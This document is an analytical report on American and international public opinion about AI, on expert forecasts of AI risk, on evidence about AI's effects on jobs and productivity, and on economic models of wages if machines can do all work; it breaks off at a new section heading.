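Democrats and Republicans differ more on whether AI is developing too quickly than on whether it will be bad for the country. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 41 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the country.

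Differences between countries are larger still. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. Products using AI made 52 per cent of respondents nervous, but 59 per cent said the products had more benefits than drawbacks, so at least 11 per cent must have agreed with both statements. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Americans were also the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, at 31 per cent, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore. Some of the nervousness in the United States may come from a sense that nobody is overseeing AI, though the survey can't show this.

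### What they are worried about

Annenberg asked Americans what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. These six show the range, in percentages of all adults:

| Area | Negative | Positive | Asked in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal privacy and data security | 69 | 6 | June–July |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 11 | June–July |
| Employment and jobs | 58 | 12 | June–July |
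| Accuracy of news and information online | 51 | 12 | June–July |
| Household utility costs | 38 | 14 | February–March |
| Medical research and discoveries | 16 | 57 | February–March |

More people worry about privacy and children's safety than about jobs, although executives such as Altman focus mostly on jobs when they discuss the public's fears. Concern about jobs is growing. In Pew's June survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. When Gallup asked about ten years, 79 per cent expected a reduction.

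Far fewer people expect AI to harm them personally. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29 per cent of respondents said they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, but 30 per cent of the sample had no job to lose. Among those who were working, about 41 per cent were worried, which is still well below the share who expect harm to employment in general.

The list of possible answers can affect how often people name electricity bills as a concern. In a poll that RealClearPolling reported in February, 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, ahead of job losses at 21 per cent. In Annenberg's survey, bills came far behind jobs, and 26 per cent had no opinion about bills. The first poll also offered electricity blackouts as an answer, which may have encouraged people to think about power supplies.

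The possibility of AI escaping human control also worries people, at least when pollsters mention it. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, but they could agree with this without giving anything up. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against building superhuman AI before anyone can show it is safe, asked a harder question. In its survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, 64 per cent agreed with the group's position. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the pollster contacted people by text message and through an online panel. A campaign's poll deserves some suspicion because the campaign chooses the questions. When the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of human control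 worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption.

Annenberg's 13 areas don't include concentrated power, which Altman often stresses. The closest questions are about trust. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, and Pew found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Someone who distrusts both has good reason to dislike either of them controlling AI. But distrusting companies is different from fearing that a few of them will become too powerful, since a person could distrust companies even if they were all small.

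### What researchers and forecasters expect

The most quoted survey of AI researchers is now three years old, so it is better evidence of their views then than now. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent, so at least half said 5 per cent or more. The average was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

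Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90 per cent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10 per cent. The models' answers varied far less than the researchers' did, but they probably came from human writing in the training data, including polls like this one, so they add almost no independent evidence.

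Only 15 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If all the rest had thought the risk was zero, the true median would have been zero, so it matters whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives good reasons to doubt that they were much more likely to. The invitation didn't mention risk, the survey paid people to answer, and researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Grace admits that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. Some researchers may also have said "5 per cent" when they meant something much smaller.

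A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found instead that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be the ones who study them. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and the 2023 result suggests that researchers who know little about the subject can still be worried.

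The answer depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that visitors to a public event on AI risk at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the talks began, gave a median of around 50 per cent. That is ten times the researchers' figure, from people who had chosen to spend their time on the subject.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent forecasts, made between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The panel estimated the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The experts' median estimate of the chance of this happening by 2100 was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant,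 and 10 per cent if, by 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

In November 2025, the institute reworded a result about rapid AI progress after criticism recorded in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Its report had presented the figure as a probability, but the experts had been estimating how many other panellists would later choose the rapid-progress scenario.

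### How expert and public worries differ

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about work, the economy and medicine. The AI Index compares 1,013 experts, who had written for or presented at AI conferences, with 5,410 American adults. Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, so the figures are somewhat old. Seventy-three per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public, and 39 per cent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. But only 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expected a positive effect on elections.

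The experts are optimistic about jobs even though they expect more of AI than the public does. In another survey in the Index, the median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 per cent. (The Index's list of highlights gives the experts' figure as 80 per cent, but its chapter gives 18.) Workers can fear for their jobs without expecting AI to be brilliant, because an employer may replace them with something mediocre if it is cheap.

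The public considers an AI disaster less likely than experts and superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which are less familiar worries than unemployment or children's safety.

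A University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024, though only 4 per cent of those it contacted replied. Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril* reports that 77 per cent of the researchers and 68 per cent of the British public thought AI made misinformation worse. Yet 54 per cent of the researchers expected more benefits than risks, compared with 13 per cent of the public. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes for the London team that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about that threat. This needn't conflict with Grace's median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A researcher can accept that estimate and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening.

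According to the AI Index, truck driving is one of the few occupations that experts consider to be at greater risk from AI than the public does. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway "24/7". He is most afraid of job losses, including his own.

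## Employment and output statistics: how much has changed so far

The United States does not have mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, low by the standards of the past fifty years. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

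Unemployment can stay low even when employers are hiring very few people, because the rate counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explains that the rate fell that month because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, bringing the decline over the year to 1 million. Some of those who left may be young people who gave up looking for a first job, but others retired, went back to college or left the country, and the total doesn't separate these groups. Hourly pay rose by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

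AI's most visible effect in November was to create jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that contractors and manufacturers in trades that supply data centres were still hiring. The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres has added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than trends in construction overall would predict, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

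### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded roughly 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals in a typical month of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, companies attributed about one in 340 to AI.

The count may be too high because of the "AI washing" that Altman described in February. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the early studies, points out that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. The monthly figures also swing more than changes in AI's capabilities can explain. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's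 total, but for only 1,265 in October. A few large companies can dominate a month's announcements, and some may have changed the reason they gave.

But the count may also be too low, since Goldman included only layoffs that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out jobs lost when a firm stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave. As of June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. This is better compared with the economy's monthly change in jobs than with the 1.7 million layoffs, because most of those are offset by hiring elsewhere. The loss is about an eighth of the 90,000 jobs that forecasters had expected in November.

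The figures of 319,000 new construction jobs and 208,000 layoffs don't measure comparable things, although together they seem to support Altman's belief that AI has so far created more jobs than it has destroyed. A loss of 11,000 jobs a month would also offset the construction jobs in 29 months. Goldman's data fit poorly with Altman's remark in June that the companies using AI most were hiring most. Across the industries Goldman tracks, heavier AI use is associated with weaker job growth outside manufacturing and with higher unemployment.

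The layoffs may also come later. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. A profitable company has little reason to take on the expense and bad feeling of dismissing people it could do without. If that pattern holds, few layoffs before a recession would be only weak reassurance. Losing a job can also harm workers for a long time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, writes that workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected.

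### Young workers in exposed occupations

To isolate AI's effect, economists compare occupations. An occupation is exposed if current AI can do many of its tasks, as with software development or customer service. If AI is reducing employment, employment should fall behind in exposed occupations relative to the others.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the best-known study of this kind, uses records from ADP, which runs other firms' payrolls. The latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 19 per cent relative to employment among workers of the same age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

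The method behind that figure, called difference-in-differences, is simple enough to do by hand. Imagine a town in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with 100 young people in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. If the town follows the study's figures, by June 2026 the first group has shrunk to 89 and the second has grown to 110. The first group's loss of 11 jobs is not yet an estimate of AI's effect, because other things happened to the economy in those years. The second group lived through the same years with less AI, so its growth of 10 is a guess at what would otherwise have happened to the first:

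(89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21

Exposed occupations have 21 fewer young workers than the expected 110, a shortfall of 19 per cent. Only about half of that shortfall is a fall in employment. The rest is the growth these occupations would have had if their employment of young workers had kept pace with that elsewhere.

The calculation can exaggerate the harm. If ten graduates who would have become programmers take jobs in less exposed occupations instead, the more exposed group loses ten people and the less exposed group gains ten. The estimate then worsens by 20, although nobody is out of work. Something like this probably happened, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2 per cent. They still fared worse than every older age group, where employment grew.

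Experienced workers have not fallen behind in the same way, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Young people are falling behind mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, not because they are dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at what people ask Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do. Young people fell furthest behind in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to the chatbot. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

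Other American data show a similar decline. The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of a drop in hiring. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* says the young people missing from employment would normally have moved straight from outside the workforce into a job. People who never start looking for work don't count as unemployed, so employment among the young can fall while the unemployment rate hardly moves.

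### Whether AI is the cause

The town calculation assumes that, without AI, young people's employment would have grown equally fast in both kinds of occupation. This is doubtful because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, when much of their work could be done from home, and some of the later decline only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Reversing the boom accounts for the first 13 points of that loss. It doesn't explain the other 17, nearly all of which came after ChatGPT's release.

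Education is a bigger difficulty. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 per cent to 9. In a second sample it shrank from 19 per cent to 6, a gap that could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may do best at what colleges teach from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect.

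The payroll records may also overstate the national decline, because ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 per cent in the payroll data and only 2 per cent in the Census Bureau's large household survey. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute most of this difference to education, health care and public administration. They do not claim to have measured how much of the decline AI caused.

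Interest rates are another possible cause, since they rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before the chatbot's release. Tucker estimated that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, and the payroll gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. Interest rates therefore probably contributed to the decline, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

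### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

An occupation can be exposed to AI without anyone in it using AI, so a more direct test is to compare people and firms that have adopted it with those that haven't. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

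A Danish study found that two years after ChatGPT's release, there was no difference in earnings or hours between workers who used chatbots and similar workers who didn't. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Employment had declined among young Danes in exposed occupations, as in America, but it had declined just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots as at those that did. This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline.

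The Danish study's records end in December 2024, when chatbots answered questions but could seldom carry out a long task alone. The study also compares employers that had adopted AI with those that had not, so it misses anything that affects both groups. If both hired fewer trainees because they expected AI to do the work soon, the study would find no difference. An American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find slower hiring of junior staff inside firms that had adopted AI.

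Work had changed in Denmark, although pay had not. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, supplied them and provided training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other tasks. Some also took on new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot had written.

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for a wider upheaval by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. If half of all secretaries became plumbers, the mix would change a lot even if total employment stayed the same. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, written with the Budget Lab, reports a broadly stable mix 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is good evidence against a general upheaval by mid-2025, but the measure could easily miss harm to young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the people in the payroll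 data, so even a sharp change in their jobs would barely alter the total.

### The same pattern in earlier recessions

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) partly reconciles these results. It uses two public sources and also subtracts what happened to older workers in the same kinds of jobs. In the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate, young workers in exposed occupations were only about 2 per cent behind up to June 2025, well within the range of chance. From July 2025 to September 2026 they were about 12 per cent behind. This may be why researchers who used public surveys in 2025 found so little, though the later gap shrinks to 2 per cent when the data are averaged another way.

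Meng and Chen then applied today's measure of AI exposure to two recessions that happened long before ChatGPT. These are the percentage changes in employment they found in exposed and other industries, for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44:

| Group | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, exposed industries | −10 | −23 | −13 |
| Young, other industries | +6 | −9 | +9 |
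| Older, exposed industries | −7 | −7 | +2 |
| Older, other industries | −6 | −10 | +7 |
| Young workers' shortfall after both comparisons | −15 | −18 | −16 |

The bottom row is nearly the same each time. Young people in these industries, many of which employ office staff, evidently lose out whenever firms stop hiring, whether or not AI is involved. A gap of this size therefore doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

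However, the recent period is unusual in other ways. There was no recession, and in the ordinary years Meng and Chen examined, the same calculation mostly gave results between −8 and +9 per cent. Older workers in exposed industries also seem to have gained jobs, whereas they lost them in the past. Employers could produce this pattern by giving junior work to AI and keeping experienced staff, but also by freezing hiring without dismissing anyone because they were nervous about the economy.

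Young people hoping to start out in an exposed occupation have good reason to worry, whatever the cause turns out to be. Based on the data, experienced workers in the same occupation have much less reason to worry about the present. The outlook for both groups depends heavily on whether AI keeps improving.

### What AI can do, and how much more people produce

AI has improved very fast since most of these data were collected. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. An agent passes a project if its work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

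The index consists of self-contained projects, so a score of 41 per cent does not mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs. Most employees also have to work out what somebody wants, remember what happened last month and take responsibility for mistakes. A client who gave the best agent 100 projects would still have to check all 100 to find the 41 good ones. The index also shows how out of date the employment studies are. The Danish records end ten months before the best agent managed one project in forty, and the payroll data end five months before the latest result, so neither can show how the newest systems will affect employment.

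Some firms already replace freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of firms' spending, found that the firms most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of labour with about three cents of spending on AI. With savings that large, a firm may switch even if the AI does a somewhat worse job. The study doesn't show that total employment fell, because firms can spend what they save on other workers.

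Programmers have used AI more than almost anyone, so their work provides early evidence of how it affects output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) per developer doubled. The share that the company later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that the developers weren't just submitting bad code to meet the target. But pull requests vary in size, so doubling their number doesn't necessarily double the amount of useful software.

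According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

A difference of that size can arise because coding is only part of the work of releasing a program. Suppose coding is 36 per cent of the work, a figure invented for illustration, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180 per cent. Coding now takes about 13 per cent of the original total time, and the other 64 per cent is unchanged. The whole job takes 77 per cent as long as before, so the team can release 30 per cent more. In general, the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Even if teams release more programs, people have limited time to try them.

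### Compared with electricity and the computer

Electricity and the computer are useful comparisons for testing Altman's claim about the "largest change" because both changed nearly every kind of work and economists have measured their effects.

People have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers or electricity. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that 39 per cent of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers took three years to reach about 20 per cent. The economic historian Paul David wrote in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first power station in New York, and did not reach half until around 1920.

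This comparison makes AI's spread look slightly more impressive than it is. A factory owner had to buy motors and rewire the building, but anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT. AI spread quickly largely because people already had the computers and networks it needed. Trying a chatbot is also a smaller step than depending on one. Businesses are adopting AI more slowly than individuals. Goldman, using Census Bureau figures, puts the share of American workplaces that use AI at 25 per cent, though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do.

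Investment also supports Altman. Goldman calculates that annual American spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1 per cent of GDP. That is a very large change in four years. But the spending reflects what companies expect from AI, and they could be wrong.

The mix of jobs gives his claim much less support. Brookings found that since ChatGPT's release, the mix has changed about as fast as it did after the computer and the internet became commercial products, which Brookings dates to 1984 and 1996. Since 2019, it has changed faster than in several earlier decades, but that period includes the pandemic. The shifts of the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s were larger, as people left farms for factories and later for offices.

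Productivity, or output per hour of work, is the measure that most clearly lags behind new technology. Electricity did little for it at first, because factory owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and left everything else alone. The large gains came in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow complained that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by about 3 per cent a year until 2004.

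Humlum and Vestergaard think that AI is in this early stage. Firms are paying for training, new procedures and people to check the AI's work before any of this produces anything to sell. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found that the gains measured inside companies were not showing up in national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data, which he took as a sign of AI's effect. He may well be right, but a single revision can't establish a rise like the one after 1995, which lasted nine years.

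National accounts could also miss part of the benefit. If a firm pays three cents for work that used to cost a dollar, recorded spending on that work falls by 97 per cent, even if the work is just as good. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, but this is hard when the product has also changed. Altman had something like this in mind in March, when he imagined people living better while measured GDP fell. But the firm will spend or invest the 97 cents it saves, or pay it to its owners, so a fall in one kind of spending needn't reduce the total.

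The evidence on adoption and investment therefore supports Altman's claim, but the evidence on jobs and output does not yet. The rise in productivity came fourteen years after IBM released its first personal computer in 1981. On the same timetable, the gains from ChatGPT would arrive around 2036. They could come much sooner, because the agents on the Remote Labor Index have improved faster than any computer of the 1980s did. But firms would still have to reorganise their work, and better agents can do only some of that for them.

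## Economic theory: what happens if machines can do all work

The first speaker in Altman's X post claims that no one will work after AGI and that the economy will collapse. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because machines that can do all the work can produce everything people produce now, and probably more. Output would fall only if something stopped the machines from running, such as a lack of buyers for what they make or of money to build and repair them.

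No economy has ever had machines that can do all work, so employment statistics can't settle what would happen if one did. Economists instead build models, simplified economies in which they state every assumption and work out what follows. They can use these models to find what someone has to assume to believe that AGI would ruin the economy, but not to predict whether AGI will arrive.

### Work as a collection of tasks

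Many of these models build on the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a collection of tasks. When a bakery buys a kneading machine, for example, its bakers lose the hours they spent kneading, which by itself reduces the demand for their labour. But bread becomes cheaper to make, so the bakery sells more of it and needs more people to shape loaves and serve customers. It may also create new tasks, such as handling online orders. Economists call these the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects, and wages depend on their relative sizes.

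In the past, new work has mostly made up for lost work, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites evidence that new work has not always kept pace over the past four decades. In the model used for *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, settles at about 60 per cent if new tasks balance automation and at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear.

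AGI would weaken this protection because it could do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, requires deciding what you want, putting it into words and judging the result, which people did long before chatbots existed. A machine with those abilities could do the new job as soon as the job was created.

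### Why wages could rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines become able to do harder tasks over time. They also assume that doing more of one task can't fully make up for neglecting another.

Automation raises wages at first in this model. Machines do the easy tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable because production requires them. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks need. Some of them have to do work that machines can also do, and competition then pulls everyone's pay down to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

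In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten machines for every worker, and a machine is as productive as a person on any automated task. By the time machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, the wage has risen to almost seven times its level without automation. It then falls by about 85 per cent, returning to that level when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. By then, output has grown elevenfold, and workers receive one eleventh of it.

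Wages in this example keep rising until shortly before they collapse. The strong demand for experienced workers in exposed occupations seen in the payroll data is therefore weak evidence about what will happen to them later. Demand could be strong now whether it will last indefinitely or wages are approaching their peak.

Speed matters as well, because workers stay scarce if owners add machines fast enough. The paper simulates four possible futures:

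- Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages grow too.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up.
- Machines can do everything after five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, when owners have built enough machines to make workers scarce again.

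Output keeps growing in all of these scenarios, and growth reaches 18 per cent a year once machines can do everything. That figure depends on the assumption that a machine produces output worth half its cost every year. Few investments return that much today, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

Restrepo (2025) works out where such an economy would end up in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, makes three main assumptions. The first is that machines can do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, including physical work through robots and social work such as therapy. The second is that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. The third is that markets work so well that no worker or computer is idle.

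If machines end up doing at least some of every kind of work, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Y is output, Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. The plus sign matters most, because it means that people in Restrepo's economy only add to a total that machines could reach without them. Today, by contrast, people and computers make each other more productive, and an office without computers or a data centre without staff gets little done.

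A worker therefore earns the value of the computing he or she saves. Suppose A is 1 and H is 10. If Q is 190, output is 200 and workers earn 10, a labour share of 5 per cent. If Q grows to 990, output is 1,000, but workers still earn 10, which is now 1 per cent. As Q keeps growing, their share shrinks towards zero, although their pay never falls.

People might go on working in this economy, but Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." If that is right, everyone could stop working without the economy collapsing.

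Restrepo is more hopeful than Korinek and Suh about total wages. Restrepo argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and live there as before, so the AGI economy must pay them at least as much as they would earn in that zone. The argument holds if they need only their own labour. If they also need land or machines, they would have to outbid the owners of AI, and Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails. Workers in Korinek and Suh's example earned seven times the original wage only because machines were doing the other tasks, and the owners of those machines could now earn more elsewhere.

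Scarce resources worsen the outlook for workers. When Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and let it account for a tenth of production, even slow automation eventually hurts workers. Wages peak after about ten years, and after about 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Growth eventually stops too, but output does not collapse.

Restrepo's end point is probably far off. The chapter puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. This is a rough guide at best, because a machine doesn't need to replicate a whole brain to do a task such as checking an invoice.

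A shortage of computing could also slow the change. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing than the economy now uses (reported in Fortune, 2026). On this argument, the extra demand would raise the price of computing, and firms would stop automating wherever computers cost more than people. In Restrepo's model, this kind of shortage makes the transition gradual, but if computing is plentiful and firms are only waiting for someone to work out how to automate a task, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay.

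### Work that stays with people

The economist William Baumol noticed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day, but hiring them costs far more. Musicians could earn more in industries where productivity had risen, so orchestras had to raise their pay too, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI and argued that the essential tasks it can't speed up would hold back growth, however well it did everything else.

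A small example shows how much this could help workers. Suppose an economy has 100 hours of labour, a unit of goods and a unit of care each take one hour to produce, and people insist on equal amounts of both. They get 50 of each. Then someone invents a machine that makes goods almost for free. All 100 hours can now go into care, so people get 100 of each. Nearly all spending goes on care, so nearly all income goes to workers. But output has only doubled, and improving the machine won't raise it further.

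This result depends on machines not doing care work, either because they can't or because people don't want them to. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society reserves for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing. *What Will Be Scarce?*, a summary of an essay by Alex Imas, similarly argues that people would spend more on human company and craft as they grew richer. It warns that this may not help poor countries that depend on commodity exports.

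Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines were good enough. Parents would probably not refuse a better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch", since they want the child to recover. The argument is weaker for football matches or weddings, where people care who is taking part. But such work would have to be a large part of the economy to replace today's wages. If people spend 5 per cent of their income on it and machines do everything else, workers as a group earn only about 5 per cent of national income.

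Another argument is that people would find work even if machines were better at everything. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, imagines an AI that is 100 times as good as a person at coding and ten times as good at care. The AI could do an hour's worth of human care in a tenth of an hour, but it could have used that time to do ten hours' worth of human coding. A person who provides the care gives up only one hour of coding, so it makes sense to leave care to people. This principle, called comparative advantage, shows that there is always some wage at which hiring a person is worthwhile.

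The argument doesn't show that anyone could live on that wage, and it depends on AI being too scarce to do both jobs. Restrepo replies that when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets the price of each. AI would be that partner, and the carer would earn what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### Twice the output and a sixth of the wages

Some invented round numbers, in constant prices, illustrate the effect on workers and owners. Suppose output is 100 and the labour share is 60 per cent. AGI then doubles output and cuts the labour share to 5 per cent.

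| | Before AGI | After AGI | After AGI, with a transfer of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 190 | 140 |

Workers lose five sixths of their income while the economy becomes twice as rich. This fall in income fits Korinek and Suh's model better than Restrepo's, in which total wages fall only if something besides labour and computing is scarce.

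A transfer of 50, about 26 per cent of the owners' 190, would restore workers' old income. Owners would still receive 140, three and a half times their old income. Giving workers 60 per cent of the new output would take a transfer of 110, or 58 per cent of owners' income. These figures assume that taxing owners does not reduce output. If owners invested less or moved abroad, there would be less to share.

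Owning capital could also make up for workers' lost wages, as a transfer would. If workers already owned a third of the economy's capital, for instance through pensions, their total income would be about 73 before and after AGI, because their capital would earn an extra 50, exactly replacing their lost wages. With a larger share, they would gain from AGI. An economy where hardly anyone works could therefore make most people richer or poorer, depending on who owns the machines.

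### How a slump could start

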